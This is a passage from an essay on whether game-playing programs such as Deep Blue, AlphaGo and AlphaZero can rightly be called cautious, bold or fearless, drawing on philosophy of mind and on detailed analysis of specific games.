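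Chandler (2000), however, suggested in *On Being Inexplicit* that the program with the early queen has a tacit desire to get its queen out, because that is the function of that part of its behaviour. On this account, the program that counts captures would want safety if its programmer added the rule to keep it safe, while the program that offers exchanges to speed up its search would not. The distinction is sensible, but it doesn't fit the case Chandler applies it to. In Cummins's control-implicit example, the early queen is an unwanted side effect of an evaluation meant for later in the game. Nothing in that program has the function of bringing out the queen, so by Chandler's test it should have no desire to do so.

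### Fodor's demand

Jerry Fodor thought that Dennett had tied beliefs and desires too loosely to the machinery. In *Psychosemantics* (1987) he argued that they are states inside the head that have content and cause behaviour. His slogan, as Chandler quotes it, was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". Fodor knew that people ascribe beliefs where no such state exists, but he compared this to the way people once called all sorts of liquids water. H2O is what quenches thirst, and less pure samples count as water only because they contain it. Similarly, a belief explains behaviour only in the core cases, where there is an explicit representation. On this view, "It thinks it should get its queen out early" could be a useful remark about the program without explaining why the queen comes out.

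This is partly right, because we can't know how far a disposition extends without knowing what produces it. Suppose our three cautious programs have each played a hundred games, with similar records. An observer who knows only that they are cautious will expect them to stay cautious. That observer could not predict that the first will turn bold if someone changes the order in which it considers moves, the second if it plays at a club where people decline exchanges, and the third if its scores become so precise that close ties are rare.

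The computer scientist John McCarthy made a related objection in his notes on Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1990), where he rejected the idea that prediction is the only goal of science. Someone could predict the paths of the planets as accurately as they liked, he wrote, and still know nothing about the conservation of energy or momentum.

All this supports looking inside the machine, but not Fodor's claim about what we have to find there. We know exactly why each of the three programs plays quietly, and none of the explanations involves an explicit representation of the need for caution. Cummins went further and argued that executed rules are the basic explanation in cognitive science, because a representation has no effect unless the system executes some instruction for using it. A system also couldn't store all its rules as beliefs, because it would then need more beliefs about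 how to apply those, and so on for ever, as Dennett had noted, alluding to Lewis Carroll.

Fodor could accept this and say that an executed rule is neither a belief nor a desire. Cummins agreed, at least about belief. The remaining dispute is whether the looser description explains anything. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, complained that everyone already accepted that talk of beliefs is useful, and that Fodor had given no argument for moving from there to explicit inner states. In the 1991 paper, Dennett argued that the order we see in behaviour can instead come from many small causes shaped by selection or good design. A system can then follow a wise rule without representing it, just as a bird's wing follows the principles of aerodynamics. This account fits chess programs rather well. If a programmer keeps whichever version wins the most games, the engine could end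 up avoiding unclear positions without anyone, including the programmer, ever having formulated that rule.

Fodor's demand has even less force when applied to the word "cautious". His argument concerned states such as believing that it will rain, whose content can be true or false, whereas "cautious" describes a way of acting. Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, quotes Fodor's early definition of a behaviourist as someone who holds that every mental term used in psychological explanation is logically connected to some description of behaviour. We can reject this connection for "believes", since people can hide what they believe for a lifetime, and still accept it for "plays cautiously", since it would be odd to insist that a player who took every gamble on offer had been playing cautiously.

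### Searle's room and McDermott's labels

John Searle's objection would apply even to a program that met Fodor's demand. Searle distinguished real mental states from "as-if" ones. When we say that a dry lawn is thirsty, we mean only that it behaves in some respects as if it were. In *I Married a Computer*, a 1999 article in the New York Review of Books, he made a similar argument about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten Kasparov two years earlier. He argued that Deep Blue did not know it was playing chess, because it did not know anything. Its programmers used symbols to stand for pieces and moves, but the symbols meant nothing to the machine, in his view, and could just as well have stood for dance steps.

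Searle supported this with a chess version of his Chinese room. A man who has never heard of chess sits in a room and follows a rule book for exchanging meaningless symbols. People outside read the symbols he hands out as strong chess moves. Turing came close to acting this out when he worked through his program's rules on paper, except that he knew what the symbols meant. We can add that the rule book might produce very careful chess even if the man following it were a reckless gambler in private life, so any caution in the moves isn't his.

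The usual reply is that the man only does the job of a processor, and if anything is playing cautiously, it is the whole arrangement of man, book and symbols. Bennett gave a reason to look beyond the man. He argued that what an animal believes and wants depends on how it would move in many different surroundings, so examining the animal alone could never show what it believes or wants. Even if Searle accepted this, none of these arguments would force him to give up his claim that there is no real meaning without consciousness.

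Searle's objection is too general to help much with the question of style, though. If Searle is right, no program is cautious in the full sense that a person is, even one that calculates the spread of results for each move and picks the narrowest. On his view, its symbols would be as meaningless as those in an engine that doesn't do this, yet the two would play differently, and players would notice. His argument gives us a reason to deny that an engine means to be careful or minds losing, but no reason to think that players are mistaken about the difference in the moves.

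McDermott (1976), himself an AI researcher, mocked his colleagues in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* for "wishful mnemonics", or naming parts of a program after what they hoped those parts would do. A programmer who calls a routine UNDERSTAND may soon believe that it understands. McDermott suggested renaming it something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone is still impressed.

Chess programs are full of suggestive labels. A programmer may well call the penalty for open lines near the king KING_DANGER. If we rename it G0034, we see only a number that goes up when certain pawns are missing. It might still be related to danger, but we would have to show that positions with a high G0034 go wrong more often than other positions with the same overall score. The label is easier to justify for the figure that Iida and colleagues called risk. Even if it were named G0034, anyone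 reading the code could see that it measures what the program stands to lose by trusting its prediction of the opponent, and "risk" is a fair name for that.

As that example suggests, a label can be justified. Dennett had described the same problem as a loan. A theorist who calls something in a system a signal or a command takes out "a loan of intelligence", because signals need something to understand them, and must repay it later by showing how simpler parts do the understanding. A menu that offers an "aggressive" or a "defensive" setting takes out the same kind of loan. The engine's makers could justify those labels by showing that the setting changes how widely the engine's results are spread while its strength stays the same.

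McDermott's test applies to names for parts of a program. Someone who calls an engine cautious after watching it play two hundred games is describing how it plays, not naming a part, so renaming every variable in the code would make that description no better or worse.

### The timid human player

Most of these arguments hold the machine to a standard that people may not meet themselves. Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which ridiculed the picture of the mind as a "ghost in the machine", had already attacked the assumption that an intelligent act must follow an inner act of consulting a rule. A chess player can consult a rule stupidly or sensibly. If acting sensibly always required consulting a rule first, then consulting that rule sensibly would require consulting another, and so on without end, so the player could never move.

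Ryle thought that many words for mind and character name dispositions, as "brittle" does for glass. When we say that a man boasted to a stranger from vanity, we mean that he does whatever he thinks will bring admiration whenever he sees a chance of it, and so boasting is just like him, not that he felt a twinge of vanity first. Ryle added that such traits show themselves in far more ways than brittleness does. Jane Austen had to describe a character's actions, words and feelings in many situations to convey one kind of pride. Bennett's condition leads to a similar point, since a trait that showed itself in only one way would hardly need a word like "pride" or "caution".

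A club player might exchange queens at the first opportunity, never give up a pawn, and offer draws in positions that she ought to win. Everyone at the club would call her timid, but she may never have thought "I should avoid risks", and she might sincerely deny that she avoids them. Perhaps a teacher drilled these habits into her when she was eight. Cummins gave a similar description of experts who repair appliances. A novice remembers that an appliance won't start when it is unplugged and reasons that the plug is worth checking, while the expert just checks the plug. He concluded that inexplicit information drives human thinking as well as computers. In 1991, Dennett reused the remark about the early queen as an example of a quirk in a person's beliefs.

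The parity argument applies the same standard to the engine and the club player. If an engine can't be cautious because it doesn't represent the need for caution, then the club player can't be timid unless she represents it. But her friends called her timid because of how she played, without knowing what was in her head, and they wouldn't take it back if a brain scan found no such representation. The lack of one is therefore no reason to refuse to call the engine cautious either.

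The argument rebuts the claim that engines have no style because they apply no concepts. Showing that a particular engine is cautious still takes evidence from its games. The argument also doesn't show that engines have the other traits that go with human timidity. The club player, for example, may sleep badly before a match, drive slowly, and play more boldly after a friend has talked to her. "Cautious" is a better word for an engine than "timid", which suggests fear.

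Ryle's own account implies a more serious limit. The vain man does whatever he *thinks* will bring admiration, so he must have some idea of what people admire, even if he has no idea that he is vain. A cautious player likewise needs some way of telling safe moves from dangerous ones. A man might draw most of his games because he knows only one opening, which happens to be dull. We might call him cautious at first, but we would stop once we learned that his quiet play had nothing to do with danger and that he would have played a wild gambit just as happily if his teacher had shown him that instead.

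If we judge engines by the same standard as people, then an engine doesn't need to represent the thought that it should play safe in order to be cautious, because people can be cautious without that thought. But it does have to respond to danger, as people do. The program that counts captures responds to danger to the extent that captures correlate with danger. The program that offers exchanges to speed up its search is like the man with one opening.

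## 1996 and 1997: Deep Blue is called fearless, then cautious

IBM's chess machine Deep Blue played two matches against Garry Kasparov. A grandmaster said in February 1996 that it had no fear, but in May 1997 Kasparov credited it with a sense of danger. Its developers later published an account of its design, and IBM released logs of its calculations before each move of the 1997 match, so we can compare these descriptions with what the machine was doing.

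### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue combined search and evaluation much as Shannon had proposed, but on a far larger scale. The paper *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) mainly describes the 1997 version, in which 480 purpose-built chips examined about 126 million positions a second. In three minutes it could follow every line to an average depth of 12.2 plies, or about six moves by each side.

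Deep Blue searched some lines much further than others. When a move left the opponent only one good reply, or very few, the program gave that line some credit. Once the credit passed 2, the program rounded the excess up and searched that many plies deeper, so a credit of 2.5 added one ply and a credit of 3.25 added two. Each side had its own credit, and whenever the program used some of one side's, it took the same amount from the other's, which kept the search from continuing forever. A sequence of threats and forced replies could reach almost 40 plies, while a quiet line might stop at 12.

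The team described the minimum depth for every line as "insurance" against simple errors. Programmers already knew how to search deeper by dropping lines that looked bad, but Campbell and colleagues did not think the evidence for these methods was strong enough. They made a cautious decision, knowing that they were giving up a deeper search in exchange for protection against simple errors.

The evaluation added up values for about 8,000 patterns. Several concerned king safety, such as the pawns sheltering a king and the enemy rooks on nearby files. The program scaled king safety by the number of pieces left, so that it counted fully in the middle of the game and hardly at all in an endgame. Suppose threats to Deep Blue's king lowered its score by 0.8 of a pawn with most of the pieces on the board, but by only 0.1 after several equal exchanges. Those exchanges would raise its score by 0.7.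 The team pointed out that this made the machine more likely to trade pieces when its own king was the less safe one, as a careful human player does.

The king-safety figure arguably represented danger, since it rose and fell with real threats and affected which move the machine played. But Deep Blue added it to the total in fractions of a pawn, like every other figure. If a capture gained 1 point and reduced king safety by 0.8, Deep Blue made the capture. The total did not distinguish a pawn that was certainly lost from an attack that might fail or might end in mate.

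A table labelled "contempt" had more to do with variance. It let the team raise or lower the value of a draw to suit the opponent and the state of the match. The team again judged whether a draw would be welcome on a given day.

The machine also had a rule for taking extra time. Before each search it set a normal time target, which was roughly the time left divided by the number of moves it still had to make. It also set a later limit of about a third of the time left. If nothing unusual had happened when the normal time ran out, it played its best move. If that move's score had just dropped by 15 points (0.15 of a pawn) or more, it kept searching until it found a move within 15 points of the old score, finished searching to the current depth, or reached the later limit. The team called this "panic time". The conditions for it arose often, but the machine reached the later limit only once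 in the 1997 match.

In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), Campbell said that Deep Blue gave itself more time if things were going wrong. It also did so when a new move seemed about to score better than expected. McDermott's advice about suggestive names applies to calling this "panic", because an unsettled score triggered the extra time, whether the score was rising or falling.

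A score that changes as the search deepens is a rough sign of uncertainty. If a move was worth +0.55 at one depth and +0.32 at the next, the first score was at least slightly wrong, and the second may be too. Deep Blue used this sign to decide how long to search, so it had a crude measure of its own uncertainty, but it did not use that measure to choose between moves. Given one move that had scored +0.30 at every depth and another whose score had varied before ending at +0.31, it would have played the second, though a nervous player might well prefer the first.

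### Game 1, 1996: taking pawns with the king under attack

The 1996 machine was an earlier version that had 216 chips and searched 50 to 100 million positions a second. It played White in the first game of the match. While Kasparov was building an attack on its king, it used moves 28 and 29 to send a knight to the other side of the board and take a single pawn on b7. Its queen had already taken another pawn on that side. The knight got back in time to join an attack on Kasparov's king, and Kasparov resigned on move 37.

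The columnist Charles Krauthammer collected reactions to Deep Blue's play in *Kasparov*, a TIME essay on the match. The grandmaster Robert Byrne said the machine had taken "crazy chances", and commentators at the match called one of its moves "insane". Another grandmaster, Yasser Seirawan, said, "The machine has no fear".

Krauthammer thought Seirawan meant more than that a computer cannot feel fear. He compared the knight's trip to a general at Gettysburg sending his soldiers to pick apples just before the enemy charges. That would be mad unless the general had worked out the path of every bullet and knew his men would be back in time. According to Krauthammer, Deep Blue had done the equivalent by calculating every combination of Kasparov's available moves and establishing "with absolute certainty" that it would win the race by one move. A player who knows the outcome is not taking a risk,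 even if the position looks dangerous.

The argument is valid for a line that the program has calculated to the end. Such a line is a sham sacrifice in Spielmann's sense, and playing it takes no courage. Krauthammer also accepted that the machine's calculations were certain only up to its horizon, which he put at 10 or 15 moves.

But it is very unlikely that Deep Blue had examined everything even that far ahead. In a typical position with 30 legal moves, even a program that skips every line it can safely ignore must examine about 2 × 30^10 positions to look ahead ten moves by each side. At 100 million positions a second, that takes more than four months. Even the faster machine of 1997 covered every line to only about six moves by each side, or 12 plies. Counting from the knight's first move towards the pawn, the game lasted 19 plies, ten by White and nine by Black. A 12-ply search from that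 point would have ended just after Kasparov gave check on move 33, with his attack at its height.

The machine could follow the most forcing lines further than that, and many of the important lines were forcing because the game was a race between two attacks. It could also recheck its calculations on each move. Taking the pawn was therefore probably justified, but the justification depended partly on the machine's evaluation of unfinished positions and on its having extended the right lines. The certainty of its calculations also depended on the program working properly. The final chips had arrived only three weeks before the match, and Campbell told the Computer History Museum that programming errors caused crashes during the match.

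Krauthammer's argument therefore works best for uncertainty. The further the machine calculated, the less likely it was to have misjudged the move, and it had calculated far more than any of the spectators, who mistook their own doubts about the move for a gamble by the machine. The argument has less bearing on variance. If the calculation fell short of the end of the game, a mistake in a race between two attacks would probably have lost Deep Blue the game, whereas a quieter move might have left it room for error. A minimax program never speculates, so speculation played no part in the move.

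Later computer analysis supports the view that Deep Blue played this game competently. In *Performancerating of Kasparov and Deep Blue in their matches*, JBNielsen checked the games with the engine Rybka 4 at 30 seconds a move. For this game he got performance ratings of 3123 for Deep Blue and 2168 for Kasparov. He asked readers not to take the experiment too seriously, and a rating from one game means little, but a gap that large does not suggest that Deep Blue's moves were crazy.

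What should someone who believed that the machine was fearless have expected next? The simplest prediction is that it would go on taking pawns while its opponent prepared an attack. In the fifth game of the 1997 match it did something similar. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, reported that it ignored a pawn that Kasparov was advancing and played for an attack of its own, which saved the game. In the second game of that match, however, it declined to go after pawns even though its own king was in no immediate danger. (The team had redesigned the evaluation between the matches, so the two games are not a clean test of one machine.)

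Krauthammer's version gives a more careful prediction, that the machine would look fearless when the danger lay within its horizon and that strong players could beat it by planning for what lay beyond. Kasparov won three of the remaining five games in 1996 and drew the other two, which fits. But the useful part of this prediction is the horizon, and we could state it without mentioning fear.

### Game 2, 1997: the pawns that Deep Blue left alone

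Kasparov lost the second game of the rematch after a long defence. Before the 36th move, Deep Blue, playing White, was pressing on Black's pawns on the left side of the board, and its queen could invade at b6. The Independent's *Chess* column reported that grandmasters in the audience expected 36.Qb6, and Kasparov apparently did too. His aide Mig Greengard told the radio producer Foo, in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that Kasparov had lures that computers always fell for and set one in this game.

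In notes that Albert Silver (2015) reprinted in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, the grandmaster John Nunn explained what was wrong with taking the pawns Black offered. After 36.Qb6 Rd8 37.axb5 Rab8 38.Qxa6, White is two pawns up, but Black plays 38...e4, which opens a diagonal for the bishop behind the pawn and lets the queen come to e5, near White's king. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns with 36.axb5 axb5 and then played 37.Be4, which put its bishop directly in front of the black pawn and left Black's pieces no way out. Nunn called this "a cruel move" and found that home computer programs such as Fritz and Hiarcs readily took the pawns.

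Two weeks later, Kasparov wrote in *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch* that the machine had refused to enter a position with a decisive short-term advantage, "showing a very human sense of danger". He had suggested during the match that a human might have helped it.

The log for move 37, which the programmer Robert Hyatt, in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, posted in a forum thread, is less dramatic. These are the scores in pawns as the search went deeper:

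| Depth | Time so far | 37.Qb6 | 37.Be4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 seconds | +0.53 | not yet preferred |
| 10 | 33 seconds | +0.55 | not yet preferred |
| 11 | 182 seconds | +0.32 | +0.37 |

Deep Blue ranked the queen move first until it searched one ply deeper and the move's score fell by 0.23. The bishop move then scored 0.05 higher, and Deep Blue played it after 199 seconds. At depth 10, its main line after 37.Qb6 had already included the bishop's move to e4, three moves later.

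A fall of 0.23 is large enough to trigger panic time, but only if the normal time has run out, and there is no sign in this log that Deep Blue took unusually long. *Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014) printed the logs for five other moves of the match, which show searches of between 170 and 234 seconds. Schaeffer and Plaat wrote that the machine spent about 15 minutes on 37.Be4, but the log contradicts them. Panic time may have mattered one move earlier. *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5* (Mader, 2006) used the logs to put the time for move 36 at almost seven minutes, about double the usual.

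Other programs can make the same switch. When Hyatt gave his own program, Crafty, the position at move 37, it first rated the queen move best, at about +1.1. One ply deeper, that score dropped to +0.51, and after about half a minute Crafty switched to the bishop move at +0.70. In Hyatt's view, Kasparov had simply miscalculated when he thought 37.Qb6 won a pawn.

Move 36 is harder to reproduce. Mader ran Fritz 9 for 21 hours and Deep Shredder 9 for 47 hours, long enough for each to examine more positions than he estimated Deep Blue had. Both still chose 36.Qb6, though Shredder's score for it had fallen from +1.14 to +0.52. This result casts some doubt on Campbell's remark, about six months earlier, that modern computers could replicate practically every move Deep Blue played. By 2015 the remark had more support. Silver reported that the leading engines of the day, Houdini 4, Stockfish 6 and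 Komodo 8, all chose 36.axb5, as Deep Blue had.

Komodo also found that 36.Qb6 was perfectly good as long as White followed it with Be4 instead of taking the pawns. So the danger that Kasparov thought the machine had sensed came from taking the pawns, which Deep Blue might not have done, rather than from the queen move itself.

Kasparov was partly right. Black's counterplay was a real danger, and the machine's moves prevented it. At move 37 the machine also responded to that danger in a sense, because the queen move's score fell once the search went deep enough to show what Black could do. But it would have responded the same way to anything that lowered the score, even a quiet variation in which White slowly lost a quarter of a pawn.

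The choice at move 37 is close to a fair test of caution, because Deep Blue's scores for the moves differed by only 0.05 of a pawn at the end. But a lasting preference for safety should not change with search time, and Deep Blue would have played 37.Qb6 if it had moved after 33 seconds. Hyatt saw similar switching back and forth in his own tests and concluded that the choice depended mostly on how long the program searched.

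There may be more caution in how Deep Blue reached this position. Its evaluation gave rooks about half the value of an open file when the pawn in front of them could capture an enemy pawn, and the team thought this was critical in the game. White's rooks stood behind such a pawn from move 25 until the exchange on move 36. Because the evaluation already counted part of the open file's value, opening the file would have raised the score by less. Spectators could reasonably call the delay patience, though the rule is about rooks and pawns and doesn't involve risk.

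A machine with a human sense of danger should have kept preventing counterplay, but eight moves later, with the game nearly won, Deep Blue allowed it. The machine played 45.Ra6 and scored its position at about +1.6; its predicted reply was a queen exchange. Instead, 45...Qe3 would have let Kasparov draw by perpetual check. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, the drawing line ran slightly beyond the machine's search horizon. Silver found that Komodo 8's score dropped from about +2 to +0.40 within seconds once the rook move was on the board.

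Kasparov missed the draw too, and resigned. He said he had "trusted the machine's calculations" and thought it would not overlook such a possibility. This view of the machine hurt him. If he had thought of it as a program that plays the best move it can find within a limited depth, he would have had a reason to look for checks that went on longer than it could calculate. That description also accounts for both the pawns it took in 1996 and the pawns it left alone in 1997.

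Kasparov had expected a computer to be greedy. That was a good prediction for the programs he knew, but in the same game Deep Blue left his pawns alone. Campbell later advised against trying to predict a computer opponent in this way. He thought it better just to play reasonable moves, because people rule out strange continuations that a program will examine.

### Game 1, 1997: a rook move without a reason

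The day before, Kasparov had won the first game of the rematch. By move 44 he had two pawns close to becoming queens. Deep Blue could have held out a little longer with the rook check 44...Rf5+. Instead it moved the rook to d1, which did nothing to stop the pawns, and the game ended after Kasparov's next move.

Some people later explained the move by saying that Deep Blue rejected the check because it had seen that the check also lost, many moves later. A machine that could see that far would be terrifying. *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* (Friedel, 2014) reports that the statistician Nate Silver said in the film that the move was "so bad that Kasparov thought it was good". Boyd (2015) and The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* also repeat the story that Kasparov took the move for a sign of deeper thought.

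The explanation has some basis in the chess. In analysis that Friedel reprinted, Nunn showed how White could answer the check with 45.Ke3, and he followed one line as far as move 58. Anyone who took the intentional stance and assumed that Deep Blue had a good reason for its move could find one in Nunn's analysis.

But the stance is reliable only while the machine is working as designed, and on this move it wasn't. Campbell told Foo that "near the end of game one" the machine had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, but at the last second it switched and played a random move "due to a bug in the program". Hsu gives the same account in his book *Behind Deep Blue*, which another member quoted in Hyatt's forum thread, and names both moves. The same bug had already made a smaller version of the machine give away a pawn in a training game against the grandmaster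 Larry Christiansen, and Hsu traced that mistake to the program's handling of time.

Several accounts put the bug in the wrong game. A later article in TIME suggested that it produced the surprising move in game 2 that made Kasparov suspect cheating. Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) linked the random move to Kasparov's phrase about a sense of danger, and added that the team fixed the bug only after game 4. Campbell's account puts it in game 1, and Hsu wrote that Joe Hoane, one of the programmers, fixed it that night. The log for 37.Be4 also shows an ordinary search in which one move overtook another, so no bug is needed to explain that move.

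It is less clear whether the rook move affected Kasparov. Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic in it, and he guessed that this led Kasparov to overestimate the machine. Greengard asked Kasparov, who called the idea ridiculous and said the move had no impact on him. Kasparov's 1997 article supports his denial. In it, he wrote that his strategy had worked perfectly in game 1 and that game 2 was the one that left a scar. He gave the rook move no special importance.

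It was reasonable to look for a hidden reason. While preparing Deep Blue, the team often saw moves that upset them and assumed there was a bug. After a long investigation, they would find that every other move was worse. Campbell said that as the programs improved, a strange move was almost always a good move. An outsider who knew this, but not about the training game against Christiansen, would have had good grounds to think the rook move was deep.

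Game 2, played the next day, gave reason to doubt that belief. Deep Blue overlooked a draw that, in the line Silver gave, reaches its repeated checks within 14 plies. Nunn's line after the rook check runs to 29. If Deep Blue had rejected the rook check because it saw to the end of that line, it should also have seen the much nearer draw.

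## 2016 to 2019: AlphaGo and AlphaZero, safe moves and bold sacrifices

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of it at the end wins. In this match the player who moved second got 7.5 extra points as compensation, and the half point ruled out draws.

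Irpan (2016) noted that commentators were surprised by seemingly bad AlphaGo moves that gave up points. One professional called its 80th move in the first game "slack". Kierulf, in *Four More Games*, wondered whether AlphaGo had already calculated that it was winning and was removing complications to reduce the risk of losing. In 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. It had led by 10 to 15 points early on, according to an Engadget report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's AlphaGo AI Defeats the World's Best Human Go Player*.

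VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) gave the popular explanation for the narrow win in its headline. After the game, DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis explained more exactly that AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its probability of winning, not the size of its win, so it always took the path it rated "the most certain path to victory, with less risk".

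But people also called AlphaGo bold. GeekWire's *AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol in Go showdown* described a "gutsy push" through the centre of the board, and Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that AlphaGo did not back down from Lee's fights.

### One goal, two styles

A made-up example shows how Hassabis's explanation can account for both descriptions. AlphaGo chooses between moves A and B in a game where it is ahead, and between C and D in a game where it is behind.

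| Situation | Move | Possible results | Average margin | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | A | wins by 1 for certain | +1 | 100% |
| Ahead | B | wins by 15 (60%) or loses by 2 (40%) | +8.2 | 60% |
| Behind | C | loses by 3 for certain | −3 | 0% |
| Behind | D | wins by 1 (20%) or loses by 20 (80%) | −15.8 | 20% |

AlphaGo plays A and D. Both moves have a lower average margin than the alternative, so a spectator who counts points sees caution in the first game and recklessness in the second. Both moves come from the goal of winning, which doesn't involve caution, recklessness or points.

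A program that maximised its average margin would play B and C. Morandin, Amato and colleagues explain in *SAI a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* that this weakens its play, because a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point, although both wins count the same.

The variance of the result follows a similar pattern. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a move that wins with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest when p is ½ and falls to 0 when the result is certain. Raising the chance of winning therefore lowers the variance when p stays above ½ and raises it when p stays below ½. Move A has a variance of 0 and B has 0.24, while C has 0 and D has 0.16. A program that only tries to win will look as if it dislikes variance when it is ahead and likes it when it is behind.

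The formula also means that in a game without draws, two moves with the same average result always have the same variance, so a player never faces a choice that would reveal its attitude to risk. AlphaGo therefore couldn't have had a risk attitude about winning and losing, though it could be cautious or reckless with points.

Fan used both kinds of description for AlphaGo's moves in the fifth game against Lee. In *Challenge Match*, a commentary that DeepMind published, he wrote that moves 76 and 78 would have taken "immense courage" for a human, since AlphaGo would have been in deep trouble if the stones it was attacking had survived. Around then, AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at between 70 and 76 per cent. Move 100, by contrast, was so "solid" that Fan thought AlphaGo must have felt very optimistic, and by then its estimate was about 85 per cent.

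It is fair to call an estimate of 85 per cent optimistic, as long as the word doesn't imply a mood. Anything like courage is harder to find in the program. A human player might know that an attack is probably right and still hesitate because the thought of failing is so unpleasant. AlphaGo's estimate already included the cases in which the attack failed, and nothing else in the program could make it hesitate.

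DeepMind itself sometimes used such words loosely. *Innovations of AlphaGo* credits the program with "a keen sense of risk and reward", which it used in exchanges where it accepted a certain loss for an uncertain gain. Hassabis was more careful after the fourth game. He had tweeted that AlphaGo made a mistake on move 79 but thought it was doing well until move 87. According to NPR's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), he then explained that by "thought" and "realisation" he just meant the output of the value network, which estimates the chance of winning. That output was around 70 per cent at move 79 and fell sharply at move 87. In Dennett's terms, Hassabis had quickly repaid his loan of intelligence by explaining which part of the program the mental words referred to.

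### What happened when AlphaGo fell behind

After that dive, AlphaGo began playing moves that made no sense. In a second post, *Wishful Thinking*, the Go programmer Kierulf called this behavior "petulance". Moves 87 and 161 were threats that Lee could easily answer, and they left AlphaGo no better off or even worse off.

Kierulf thought the search was at fault, though this looks like the desperation of a player with nothing to lose, which can be sensible, as the example of move D shows. AlphaGo estimated the value of a move partly by averaging over many simulated continuations, and in some of them the opponent ignored the threat. Suppose AlphaGo has a 10 per cent chance of winning, and a threat would leave it with 8 per cent if Lee answers and 60 per cent if he doesn't. Lee is certain to answer, but if he ignores the threat in a tenth of the simulations, the average is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 60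 = 13.2 per cent, and AlphaGo plays the threat. Minimax would have scored the threat at 8 per cent and rejected it, which is why Kierulf recommended minimax for such cases.

If he was right, these moves were not gambles. A gamble such as move D wins one game in five, whereas the threat only makes a bad position worse. The moves were not speculation either, because AlphaGo had no reason to expect Lee in particular to miss the answer. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2016) thought that it probably had no model of human players and played as if against another AlphaGo.

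Yudkowsky had written most of his essay before the fourth game, to argue that descriptions of a program's character become less useful as the program improves, until they stop being useful. People could once say that a chess program tended to move its queen a lot. With modern engines, he argued, they might as well say only that the engine played a move because it leads to a win. This is Dennett's intentional stance without any description of quirks. After AlphaGo's loss, Yudkowsky added a note that the essay was at least partly invalidated. AlphaGo did have a quirk, and an opponent who knew about it could expect pointless threats once the program fell behind.

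The fourth game also gave a reason to doubt that AlphaGo's small wins were safe. A half-point win is certain only if the program has judged the position correctly, and AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning had stood at 70 per cent just after a move that lost it the game. A contributor to a Go forum thread, *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, suggested that extra points could serve as a buffer against the program's blind spots. A human player who keeps a 15-point lead has that buffer and can overlook something and still win. AlphaGo gave it up whenever doing so raised its estimate even slightly, so it reduced the risk of losing that it could calculate but did not guard against errors in the calculation.

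Morandin and colleagues built a Go program, SAI, that could take such precautions. For each position its network outputs two numbers, the expected lead α and a number β that is higher when the result is more settled. If the program receives x extra points, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(α + x)))

A lead of 2 points with β = 1 and a lead of 10 points with β = 0.2 both give an 88 per cent chance of winning, so a program like AlphaGo would rate them equally. Losing two points would cut that chance to 50 per cent in the first case but only to 83 per cent in the second. When SAI is ahead, it can average its chances over a range of such penalties, which makes it rate the larger lead higher. Spectators would probably find this version greedier, though a player worried about mistakes might want the larger lead too.

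### How AlphaZero learned chess

Chess has draws, so DeepMind could not reuse AlphaGo's goal unchanged. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which used one method for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero started with the rules and a neural network full of random numbers. DeepMind gave it no human games to learn from and no piece values, such as a queen being worth more than a knight.

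The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and a single value, v. The probabilities serve as a first guess about which moves are worth examining. The value estimates the average result from that position, counting a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. It used these games to adjust the network so that v came closer to how the games ended and the move probabilities came closer to the choices its search had made.

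Training measured the error in v by squaring the difference between v and the result. Suppose that a certain kind of position always ends in a draw. The average squared error is v², and the best value for v is 0. Now suppose that another kind of position ends in a win half the time and a loss half the time. The average squared error is

½(1 − v)² + ½(−1 − v)² = 1 + v²

and the best value for v is again 0. The network does worse on the second kind of position, because an error of 1 remains however well it learns. That leftover error is the variance of the result. Training therefore meets variance all the time, but only as an error that it can't remove, and v carries no trace of it.

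To choose a move, AlphaZero runs thousands of simulations from the current position. Each one follows a line of play, favouring moves that the network rates as likely, that have scored well so far, or that have rarely been tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, which is then included in the average score of each move along the line. Silver and colleagues argued that averaging suits a neural network better than minimax does, because the network's errors tend to cancel out, whereas minimax passes the largest errors back to the current position.

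In matches, AlphaZero plays the move it has visited most often, which is not always the one with the highest average. If one move has averaged 0.30 over 5,000 visits and another 0.33 over 200, it plays the first. Favouring thoroughly examined moves makes some allowance for uncertainty. Deep Blue's panic time used a sign of uncertainty only to decide how long to search, while AlphaZero's visit counts also determine which move it plays. But visit counts are a crude measure of uncertainty, because they don't measure how far wrong the program's judgement of a move might be.

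### The match and the sacrifices

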